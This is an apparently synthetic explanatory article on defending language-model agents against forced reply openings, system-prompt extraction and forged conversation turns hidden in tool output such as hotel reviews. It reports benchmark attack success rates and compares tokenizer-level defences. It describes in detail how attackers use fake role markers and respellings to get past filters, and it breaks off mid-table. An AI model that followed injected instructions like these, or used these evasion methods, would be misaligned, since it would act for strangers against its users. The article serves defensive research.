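# Forced outputs, system prompt extraction and fake conversation turns: defending language model agents

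## How an agent reads a conversation, and three ways to abuse it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model can call tools, such as a browser, a mail client or a shell, and act on what they return. Companies use agents to answer email, write and run code, pay bills and book travel. The developer gives the agent standing instructions, called the system prompt, which users usually don't see. The user types requests, and the tools bring in text from outside, much of it written by strangers.

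Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model follows as an instruction. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it direct when the user sends the text and indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent retrieves. Three techniques overlap with prompt injection. In output forcing, the attacker makes the model produce a chosen text, usually the first words of its reply. In prompt extraction, the attacker recovers the hidden system prompt from the model's behaviour. A forged turn is text inside one message that imitates the start of another message, typically from someone with more authority. All three depend on the form in which the model receives a conversation.

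### One string, continued token by token

On screen, a chat is a series of separate messages. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs*, part of the manual for a widely used library for running models, describes it as a list of messages, each with a text and a role. The role shows where the text comes from: system, user, assistant (the model's replies), tool or, in many recent models, the model's reasoning.

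The model itself takes a single sequence of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. So a fixed format, called the chat template, joins the list of messages into one string and puts a role marker where each role's text begins and, in most formats, where it ends. Each model family has its own template, and using the right one affects how well the model works. For example, OpenAI warns people who run its open-weight gpt-oss models themselves that the models won't work properly without the format it designed for them.

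*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that, apart from its weights, the model has only this string. If someone deletes an exchange from the string, the model has no record of it, and if someone rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, the model continues from the rewritten version. An agent's string also grows in a loop. The model writes a tool call, and the surrounding software runs the tool, labels the result with the tool role, appends it to the string and runs the model again.

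When it is the model's turn, the software ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant message. The library from Hugging Face has a setting for this, and another that leaves the last message open so that the model continues a reply somebody else began (prefill, for short). The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. Write x for the whole input string and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the reply is a product:

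P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = ∏ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

The model conditions each token on everything in x, including the developer's rules and a stranger's hotel review. Nothing in the formula distinguishes instructions from other text, so any difference in how the model treats them has to come from training.

The formula also explains why the opening of a reply is worth attacking. If we split the reply into an opening a and a remainder b, the product becomes P(a | x) × P(b | x, a). For example, a model might open with agreement to a bad request 5% of the time and, after agreeing, carry it out 90% of the time (the numbers are invented). Without interference, it would comply in 4.5% of cases. An attacker who can write the agreeing opening removes the first factor and raises the rate to 90%.

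### Roles and their intended order of authority

Roles began as a formatting trick. In the GPT-3 era, according to Ye and colleagues, a model given a bare question might respond with another question, because that was a plausible continuation of the text. People typed labels for a questioner and an answerer into their prompts to make an answer more likely. ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with markers that software inserts and users can't edit. The tool role came later, first to return the results of simple function calls, and then became the channel for everything an agent learns about the outside world. Reasoning also got its own role. Developers added each role to solve an immediate engineering problem and didn't design the set as a security system.

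It now has to serve as one. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the roles by whose instructions should prevail in a conflict: system first, then developer (a separate role for whoever builds the application), user, assistant and tool. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) gives the same order without the developer level and says that companies increasingly train agents to respect it. Tool output comes last because an agent may use information from a web page but should never take orders from it. The assistant ranks one step above tool output, so text on a web page gains rank if the model mistakes it for something the model itself said earlier. Neither list includes the reasoning role, which Ye and colleagues consider more trusted than the user role, since a model would gain nothing by reasoning if it had to re-derive every conclusion.

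All of this describes what the model should do, but language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison wished the GPT-3 interface had one parameter for instructions and separate ones for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 editing model already had separate fields for the two, and that injections placed in the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought that separating them reliably would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture. Role markers are the closest developers have to such a separation. Models follow them imperfectly, partly because they also infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, as Ye and colleagues found.

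### A travel assistant under attack

Take a company whose travel assistant reads hotel pages and makes bookings. Its system prompt, S, sets the tone, lists partner hotels with the commission each one pays, and tells the assistant to ask before it spends money. A user writes a request, U, for a quiet room in Lisbon under 150 euros. The model responds with a tool call, C, that fetches a hotel's page. The page comes back as tool output, T, and it includes guest reviews, which anyone can post. Leaving out the role markers, the string at this moment is

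S + U + C + T + reply,

and the model is about to write the reply.

In a **forced opening**, the attacker supplies the first words of the reply, f, so the model has to continue S + U + C + T + f. If f is a statement that the booking is going ahead, the model will probably call the booking tool, when it might otherwise have asked the user a question. An attacker with access to prefill can write f directly. Any other attacker has to ask the model to begin its reply with f, which works only if the model complies.

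In a **prompt extraction**, the attacker tries to obtain the text of S. Language models are very good at copying text from their input, so preventing extraction depends on the model's training to withhold S and any filter the company puts on the output. A user who works for a rival agency might ask for the instructions outright, or set a task whose result would contain them, such as translating or correcting everything that came before. The attack succeeds if the reply reveals the commission list, verbatim or in paraphrase.

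**A forged turn.** The attacker posts a review that praises the breakfast and then imitates the end of the tool output and the start of a user message. The fake message tells the agent to book a suite at another hotel and says the user has already approved the price. T is now t + m + d, where t is genuine page text, m is the imitation marker, and d is the attacker's demand. If the model takes d for the user's words, the rule about asking before spending gives no protection, because the user seems to have approved already. How closely m can imitate a real marker depends partly on whether the company's software converts a typed marker into the template's reserved token or into ordinary subwords.

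The techniques combine easily. A forged turn can imitate the assistant as well as the user, and a fake assistant message that starts carrying out the booking is also a forced opening, or close to one. Unlike a prefill, the review sits inside T, so the genuine end of the tool output and the genuine start of the reply still follow it, and the model isn't continuing the attacker's sentence. But the context now contains what looks like the model's own earlier agreement, and the model tends to stay consistent with it.

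*Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) applied a similar idea to user messages. The attack appends a made-up exchange to the user's prompt, so that the original request appears already answered and the attacker's instruction appears to be the next task. Of its three variants, one tailors the fake exchange to the request and had the highest success rate, one uses general wording for convenience, and one uses no template, which makes it harder for keyword filters to catch. The attack used these fake exchanges to make GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 print outputs the attacker chose.

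A forced opening can also start an extraction. If f is a sentence that typically introduces a list of instructions, the most probable continuation is a list of instructions, and the model can copy the one in its input. An attacker could attempt all three attacks in a single hotel review, using a fake user message that asks for the assistant's setup text and a fake assistant message that begins to recite it. The attacker would still need a way to receive the result, perhaps through the special requests field on the booking form.

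### Who can write which part

What an attacker can do depends on which part of the string the attacker can write.

| Position | What this person can write | Attacks this allows |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted product | User messages, including pasted text and uploads | Prompt extraction; asking for a chosen opening; forged turns in typed characters |
| API caller | System prompt, user messages and, in many interfaces, earlier assistant replies and tool results; the start of the reply where the interface offers prefill | Forced openings through prefill; an invented history in genuine roles; extraction only of text the provider adds |
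| Author of a web page | Part of one tool output, with no view of the conversation | Forged turns, including fake assistant replies; extraction if the agent has a tool that can send text out |
| Operator of a self-hosted model | Every token, genuine role markers included | Any opening and any turn, exactly as the template would write it; extraction is pointless, since the operator can read the system prompt |

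Developers can accidentally erase the boundary between the first two rows. Hosted products normally add the markers themselves and neutralise any that a user types, as Ye and colleagues note of Claude. But suppose the travel company's website keeps the message list in the browser and the company's server forwards whatever list it receives. Every visitor can then write past assistant replies as an API caller can, without forging any markers.

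The web page's author appears to have the weakest position. Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor the agent's internal prompts and can change only what one tool returns. That attacker gets one attempt and no feedback within the conversation. Defenders still have the most reason to worry about this position, because the author needs no account with the company and harms someone else, whereas a user who tricks the travel assistant into booking the wrong hotel mostly hurts himself.

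Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in the operator's row, so no deployment rule can stop them from forcing the model's openings. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. An operator who serves the model to others also takes on the provider's job of applying the template correctly and preventing other people's text from being read as markers.

### The first experiments, in 2022

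*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) was the first systematic test of forced outputs and prompt extraction, and it predates models with dependable roles. It studied applications built on GPT-3, where a developer wrote an instruction such as "correct the grammar of this text" and the software pasted the user's input next to it. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reuses the 2022 paper's framework, compares this lack of separation between instruction and input to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

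Perez and Ribeiro defined two goals for an attacker: goal hijacking, which is getting the model to print a target string instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking, which is getting it to print the application's own prompt. Their tool, PromptInject, built attacks from interchangeable parts, including an instruction to ignore what came before, a run of delimiter characters to separate that instruction from the rest, and the string to print. They tried the combinations on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test.

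The best hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against text-davinci-002, the strongest model Perez and Ribeiro tested. Attacks on four older or smaller models succeeded between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time. Perez and Ribeiro took this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the evidence is limited because the results for the four weaker models don't consistently follow model size, and most of the trend depends on a single model.

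The attack's success rate varied considerably with the details of its text. It was 43.6% with no delimiter, 58.6% with a delimiter of ten characters and 56.4% with one of twenty. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes this sensitivity to delimiters as one of the paper's notable observations. A row of punctuation is a crude way to suggest that one text has ended and another has begun, and could be seen as an early form of the forged turn. The content of the target string also mattered, with a success rate of 70.0% for a harmless string and 58.6% and 49.3% for two hateful or violent ones.

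Leaking the prompt was harder. A plain demand to print it worked 2.9% of the time. Disguising the demand as a request to spell-check the prompt raised the rate to 12.1%, and adding one word to make clear that this task replaced the original one raised it to 23.6%.

These numbers come from models that are long obsolete. GPT-3 had no tools, so the worst a hijacked application could do was print embarrassing text.

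### What an attack success rate measures

Once models could call tools, researchers needed tests in which the harm was an action. Two benchmarks from 2024 became standard.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests that make an agent fetch outside content with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Of the attacker instructions, 30 aim to cause direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 32 aim to steal data. In each case, the model receives a tool output that already contains the attacker's instruction, and the attack counts as a success if the model carries it out.

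AgentDojo tests agents on whole tasks in simulated environments for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Code then inspects the environment, for example to see whether a booking exists, to measure how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's task.

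AgentDojo's travel suite closely resembles the running example. In one test case, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and the attacker wants a reservation at the most expensive hotel in Paris.

Low rates on such tests don't always mean resistance, because an agent may simply be unable to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo lets evaluators check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request and seeing whether it succeeds. Zhan and colleagues had a similar problem with their test cases, because about 30% of the attacker instructions GPT-4 drafted lacked some detail the tool required. The agent would have had to stop and ask for it, so they rewrote those instructions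 by hand. They also exclude malformed outputs from the denominator of their main figure, since such outputs don't show that the agent resisted the attack.

The attack success rate also depends as much on the attack's wording as on the model. On InjecAgent, an agent built on GPT-4 followed 24% of the plain attacker instructions, and 47% when a fixed, urgent demand to ignore everything else came before them. The same demand cut the rate for Claude-2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. A defender who tested Claude-2 only with the urgent demand would have underestimated its rate on the plain instructions by a factor of more than three.

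Chang and colleagues used both benchmarks to test a combination of a forged turn and a forced opening. They took injections that already contained forged role markers and added fake model reasoning consisting of a single word of assent. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 57.3% to 69.3% against GLM-4.5, but only from 39.4% to 40.1% against Qwen-3. On AgentDojo, it rose from 54.8% to 66.1% against Qwen-3 and fell from 51.4% to 48.6% against GPT-oss. Adding the word raised the success rate in five of the six comparisons, but the gains varied too much to predict the effect on an untested model.

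AgentDojo is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its suites. But a success rate per attempt understates what an attacker can do by trying repeatedly. If each try works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, twenty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. Debenedetti and colleagues partly account for this by sometimes running several attacks on a case and counting it as lost if any of them works. People who adapt their wording do better still. Ye and colleagues cite a red-teaming study in which human attackers reached success rates near 100% against frontier models of late 2025, even though those models scored almost perfectly on standard injection benchmarks.

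## Keep fake role markers from being read as real ones

A forged turn in a hotel review is most dangerous when the reviewer's fake role marker reaches the model as the same tokens as a real one. A company that runs its own model can prevent this because its software converts the review's text into tokens. Common software doesn't prevent it by default, and the option people usually recommend doesn't cover the markers around tool output on many models.

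### What markers add to an injection

*ChatBug* (2024) described the underlying weakness, which is that the model has to follow the chat template's format but the user doesn't. Most templates are public. A user who knows the template can end a message with the assistant's marker and the first words of a harmful reply, and the model tends to finish the reply.

Chang and colleagues extended the idea from chatbots to agents in ChatInject, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They varied the content and format of the text that the attacker puts into a tool output. The content was either a single instruction with an urgent demand to ignore everything else, or a made-up seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the attacker's task is necessary. The text was either plain or wrapped in the target model's own role markers. GPT-4.1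 wrote the conversations, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand.

They tested nine models, six of them with open weights (Qwen-3, GPT-oss, Llama-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2 and Grok-2). With a single instruction, the markers raised the average attack success rate of these six on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. The table gives the averages for all combinations. Those for conversations on AgentDojo and for plain conversations on InjecAgent are calculated from the results for each model.

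| Injected text | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, with markers | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 5.2% | 32.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Seven-turn conversation | 20.0% | 39.0% | 7.7% | 52.3% |

The averages combine very different results across models. On AgentDojo, putting markers around a single instruction raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 51.4% against GPT-oss, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama-4. Replacing the marked instruction with a marked conversation raised the rate against GLM-4.5 (20.3% to 48.1%) and Qwen-3 (54.8% to 80.5%), but lowered it against Kimi-K2 (29.3% to 13.9%). Against Qwen-3, the conversation succeeded 60.9% of the time even in plain text, so a defence that deals only with markers would fail to stop most of these attacks.

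An attack that fails to reach its goal can still keep the agent from completing the user's task. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain injection in the tool output, and 28.3% when the injection had fake role markers.

Chang and colleagues also tried writing the markers in look-alike Unicode characters. The attack's success rate fell from 54.8% to 17.5% against Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% against GPT-oss. This suggests that the exact marker matters, but it doesn't show why, because the look-alike marker differs from the original in both its text and its tokens.

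### One reserved token or several subwords

A model never receives characters. A program called the tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and replaces each token with a number, its id. The model then looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each id and computes with those vectors. For the travel assistant, the conversion usually goes like this:

1. The company's server receives the hotel page as text, including whatever the reviewer typed.
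2. The chat template joins the page to the rest of the conversation and writes genuine markers around it.
3. The tokenizer searches the joined string for entries in a table of added tokens, which includes the role markers. Each match becomes a single reserved id.
4. A subword model cuts everything else into common fragments, each with an ordinary id.

By step 3, a marker from the template is indistinguishable from one the reviewer typed, so both become reserved ids. If the company skips the table lookup for outside text, step 4 splits the reviewer's marker into fragments.

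For example, Yan Zhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the twelve-character marker that opens a turn in Qwen3 can become either one reserved token or six subwords. Both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in the web page, the request and the log. The reviewer can choose only the characters, while whoever configures the server's tokenizer determines which version the model gets.

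In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned that tokenizers which parse special-token strings in the input create security holes equivalent to SQL injection (Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). In Willison's example, the tokenizer for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model turns the assistant marker into the single id 32001 by default, but into six ordinary ids when the `split_special_tokens` option is on. Hugging Face's library had offered that option since August 2023. Willison expected the library's chat template function to handle the problem automatically, though he wanted confirmation.

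In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 tokenizers from among the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. All of them converted a marker typed in a user message to the reserved id, and 99.6% also did so through the template function. Zhan and colleagues tried six markers in vLLM, a common program for serving models, and it passed all six to the model as reserved ids, in both user messages and tool results.

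### How much the reserved token is worth

Zhan and colleagues tested how much of a forged turn's success comes from the reserved token and how much from the marker's text. They took cases from InjecAgent and replaced the tool's answer with a block that ends the tool output, opens a system message containing the attacker's instruction, then reopens a user message. They counted an attack as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

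They ran the same block under different encodings. In the Reserved condition, the tokenizer works as it does by default, and each forged marker becomes a reserved token. In the Split condition, the markers become subwords. Comparing just these two wouldn't be quite fair, because splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour on its own. The researchers therefore added a Matched condition, which keeps the reserved tokens and cuts ordinary words elsewhere in the tool output into extra pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as in Split. They define the identity gap as

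Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split),

where ASR is the attack success rate on the same cases. In a further condition, Plaintext, ordinary words such as "System:" replace the markers.

Each row below is based on 400 cases, which the researchers ran three to five times. They counted a gap as real only if it was statistically significant in every run.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap Δ (points) |
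|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
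| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

Results for Reserved and Matched are nearly equal everywhere, so the extra tokens hardly matter. On three of the four model families, the attack loses most of its success when the markers lose their reserved ids, even though the text is the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker whose markers get split succeeds 39.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for one who never used markers.

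On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, splitting the markers lowers the success rate only from 84.8% to 75.3%, while plain role labels reach just 20.4%, so the attack's success on this model depends mostly on the marker's text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowers the success rate by 39 points. Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When the researchers turned that off, the success rate with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap between intact and split markers grew to about 50 points. They conclude that the model can recognise a forged turn from its text, but often needs to reason to do so.

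Single tool calls are a fairly artificial test, so they also ran whole tasks from AgentDojo. Over 409 pairs of user task and attack, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. These gaps are much smaller than those on InjecAgent for the other three families, but the AgentDojo attacks succeed less often to begin with. In a second sample, attacks on Qwen3-8B in the travel suite succeeded 26.3% of the time with reserved markers and 4.7% with split ones. For Llama-3.1-8B in the banking suite, the rates were 22.5% and 6.7%.

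### The vector behind the marker

A reserved token differs from subwords because it has its own id and that id has its own learned vector. To find out where the effect comes from, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vector at each marker's position. They tried the average of the marker's subword vectors, the ordinary token vector closest to the marker's own, and the vector of another reserved token with a different function.

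| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of its subwords | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Another reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| For comparison: markers split into subwords | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On both models, the attack works about as well with the vector of another reserved token as with the right one. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the nearest ordinary token restores the attack completely, so a defence that blocks only reserved ids could still let the attack through.

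Zhan and colleagues attribute this to conversation training, in which reserved markers appear only where a new message really starts, so the model learns to treat their vectors as a sign that the next speaker may be giving instructions. In line with this, all three models they compared favoured the reserved marker over the split one more after this training than before it. The size of the shift varied a lot, and the comparison measured the models' preference between two tools rather than completed attacks.

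### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

In February 2026, Deng, Wu and colleagues had made almost the same comparison in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* and reached the opposite conclusion. When they split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets from the markers lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag and doesn't need special tokens.

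Zhan and colleagues repeated this measurement on their own cases and got nearly the same result, a drop from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when they let Qwen3-8B write its whole response, the same splitting lowered the attacker's success rate by 54 points. The two measurements differ because the probability was already above 99% in every case that Deng and colleagues' selection rule admits, so even a big loss of influence would barely change it. In the repeated measurement, the researchers also had to write the beginning of a tool call and then see which tool the model would name, which presumably hides the cases in which the model wouldn't have called a tool on its own. With the same method, Llama-3.1-8B showed a drop of 40 points.

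Deng and colleagues were right that the text matters on Qwen3-8B, and the bracket result supports them. But a defender still can't ignore how markers reach the model. Someone who tests a defence should count completed attacks and distrust any measure that starts near 100%.

### Re-encode, strip, escape or reject

A company that finds a marker in a web page or an email has four main options: re-encode the marker as subwords, strip it out, escape it by changing some of its characters, or reject the document. The choice also affects harmless text, because bug reports, the source code of most agents, and manuals about chat templates contain markers.

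**Re-encoding** keeps every character. Yang and colleagues built a version that inserts the template's own markers directly as reserved ids and passes all other text through a copy of the tokenizer whose table of added tokens is empty. The company can't switch on a splitting option for the whole conversation, because that would split the genuine markers too.

This kind of encoder has almost no effect on ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues ran 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent through a similar encoder, and no tokens changed. In a separate run without attacks, the agent completed 69.0% of user tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise.

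**Stripping** deletes the marker, which damages any text about markers. A filter can only delete markers it recognises, so an attacker can often evade it. Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their templates, and the injections still outperformed plain ones on all three models tested. Deng and colleagues tested a filter that removes tags from tool output. On Qwen3-Max, it cut the success rate of an attack using an official template from 53% to 14%, but the success rate of an attack using templates found by automated search fell only from 68% to 42%.

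**Escaping** replaces characters so that the marker no longer matches. Web developers routinely escape HTML, and some prompt-building tools do the same. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examined Handlebars, the default format for prompt templates in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Its escaping changes angle brackets, so it breaks every marker made of them. It doesn't change colons or Markdown headings, and because Llama-2's format also uses square brackets, it breaks only some of that format's markers. On GPT-4o mini, escaping lowered the success rate of Llama-3-style markers from 56% to 12%, while labels that end in a colon succeeded 100% of the time with or without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost all of the attacks, with or without escaping. HTML escaping also rewrites every angle bracket, ampersand and quotation mark in harmless documents,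 which is a nuisance for an agent that reads code.

**Rejecting** any document that contains a fake marker is the safest way to handle the marker itself. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, can be set to reject text containing special tokens. But if a travel assistant rejects such documents, anyone who can post a review can stop it from reading a hotel's page by typing one marker. Chang and colleagues saw a similar problem with detectors that discard a whole tool output once they flag it, which often leaves the agent unable to finish the user's task.

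Yang and colleagues compared re-encoding, stripping, escaping and masking (replacing the marker with a placeholder) on five open-weight models. To measure the damage to harmless text, they asked the models to copy a block of markers, name the first one, count them, or rewrite the block without them. The first column shows the share of correct answers, and the others show attack success rates when the system prompt contained only a task description.

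| Treatment | Correct on harmless text with markers | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Strip | 2.2% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Mask | 23.0% | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Escape | 24.1% | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Re-encode | 59.9% | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% |

Re-encoding preserves harmless text best by a wide margin. Doing nothing scores badly on this measure because a model that copies a reserved marker may end its own turn. Re-encoding has mixed security results. It nearly eliminates successful attacks through forged tool results, though the average covers only two models and most of the drop comes from one. It lowers the success rate of forged user turns by only 7.1 points, less than stripping does, and it makes forged system turns more successful, perhaps because the attacker's text now stays inside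 the live user message.

These results seem to clash with the gaps of 39 to 66 points that Zhan and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues gave the models simple text tasks, such as classifying a sentence, and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a chosen string. An injection without any markers already worked 62% of the time, which left little room for the reserved token to raise the success rate.

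Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the user's message as data cut the success rate of plain injections on Llama-3.1-8B to 4.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Re-encoding lowered that rate to 50.0%, and on Ministral-3-8B it lowered the rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. The added sentence alone stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma-4-31B and none on gpt-oss-20b.

Re-encoding helps most when something else already makes the model resist plain injections. It's the best default for most agents because it has so little downside. Stripping markers as well makes sense when documents, such as hotel reviews, have no legitimate reason to contain them.

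### Where the usual fix fails

The `split_special_tokens` option re-encodes only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning as special, so these stay reserved even with the option on, and no error message appears.

Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option left intact at least one such marker that an attacker could use. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are among those affected, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss aren't. Yang and colleagues counted individual tokenizers, used a broader test, and found that 56.6% of them remained open to forgery with the option on.

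This hole is a problem for agents because strangers' text reaches them through tool output. An attacker can use the uncovered markers to end the current tool result and start a fake one. Zhan and colleagues measured differences of 9.4 to 19.9 points between reserved and split versions of this attack. The attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than a forged system turn on every model they tested, so the option still blocks the more effective attack.

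Developers who notice this problem may try to call the tokenizer's subword component directly. This skips the steps that prepare the text, so it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji, all without warning. A developer who tests only with markers in plain English characters won't see the damage. The reliable method is to keep the whole tokenizer and remove only the table of added tokens. In some models, such as Kimi-K2, the reserved ids are part of the basic vocabulary, so the encoder also has to exclude them explicitly.

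Even with a perfect encoder, an attacker can use alternative spellings of the role markers instead of the real ones. Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries 115 to 133 such spellings per model, picks the one that works best on one set of cases, and uses it on another set. None of the spellings contains a reserved token.

| Model | Best attack without the defence | Defence on, six fixed respellings | Defence on, after the search |
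|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The search brings the attacker's success rate within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate. On three of the models, the best spelling replaces the markers with ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the reserved tokens, as the vector replacement test on Llama-3.1-8B suggests. *MetaBreak* (2025) had already used such ordinary tokens to get past filters for special tokens.

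If tested against only the six fixed respellings, the defence would have appeared to remove about 45 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but it removes about 6 against a persistent attacker. Re-encoding stops an attacker who copies a published template into a web page, but it can't be the only safeguard that keeps text in a review from triggering the booking tool. An attacker can also imitate the style of a role without using any marker.

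### A check on the token ids

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can test the encoding without generating a single reply. Yang and colleagues state the property to aim for as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker might write,

where E is the function that converts outside text into ids and C is the set of reserved ids that the template uses. In words, no outside text may ever produce a reserved id. The following test covers the failures described above:

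1. Render a few conversations that include tool calls, tool results and reasoning, and collect every reserved id that appears. Then add the tokenizer's remaining added tokens, whatever the configuration declares about them.
2. Put each marker into a user message and into a tool result, and send both through the same code that production uses. Do the same with a harmless word in the marker's place. Each reserved id should appear equally often in both versions; one extra occurrence means that the marker got through.
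3. Repeat this with added spaces, line breaks and Unicode variants. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered markers, and 5.1% of them still produced a reserved id with the splitting option on.
4. Decode the ids of the outside text and compare the result with the original, using samples with leading spaces, accents and emoji. Text without markers should produce the same ids as before the fix.

The test has to use the token ids that enter the model, since a log of the text looks the same whether or not the defence works. If one component splits the markers but passes the conversation on as text, the next may tokenize it again and turn the markers back into reserved tokens. The test is worth repeating whenever the model, the template or the serving software changes.

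Customers of a hosted API can't do any of this, because the provider tokenizes their text and keeps the token ids on its side. Some providers reject or neutralise reserved markers, but a customer can't verify that this covers tool results as well as user messages.

A customer can compare the success rates of injections with and without fake role markers. Chang and colleagues did this with three closed models, using templates from open ones. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. With the template of Gemma-3, a related open model, the rate against Gemini-2.5-Pro rose only from 8.2% to 10.3%. A rise like GPT-4o's shows that the product is vulnerable, but the customer can't tell whether the provider let reserved tokens through or the model responded to the text alone. If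 reserved tokens are getting through, only the provider can fix it.

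## Test whether the model knows who is speaking

Suppose the travel company encodes every hotel review correctly, so no reviewer can produce a genuine role marker. A reviewer can still write something that sounds like a customer's order, and many models will respond as if the customer had given it. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion: the model treats text as coming from a different role than the one its markers indicate. A defender has to test for role confusion separately, because a model that refuses every well-known attack can still be bad at telling who is speaking.

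### Recognising a role or remembering an attack

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that ignores an order in a web page because the order came from a tool and one that ignores it because it resembles attacks from training. Recognising the role should also work against new attacks, whereas a remembered pattern only helps until someone finds wording that doesn't match it.

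Most benchmarks can't distinguish between these because they only put attacks in the role with less authority. Wang and colleagues therefore tested both roles. They wrote system prompts that restricted what an assistant could do in fields such as finance and law, and user requests that broke the restriction. Then they added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system prompt. A model that recognises roles should keep refusing when the sentence is in the user's message and mostly comply when it is in the system prompt, since developers can lift their own restrictions.

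They gave this test to GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning (further training) on data based on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks the roles by authority.

| Model | Refuses when the user lifts the restriction | Refuses when the system prompt lifts it |
|---|---|---|
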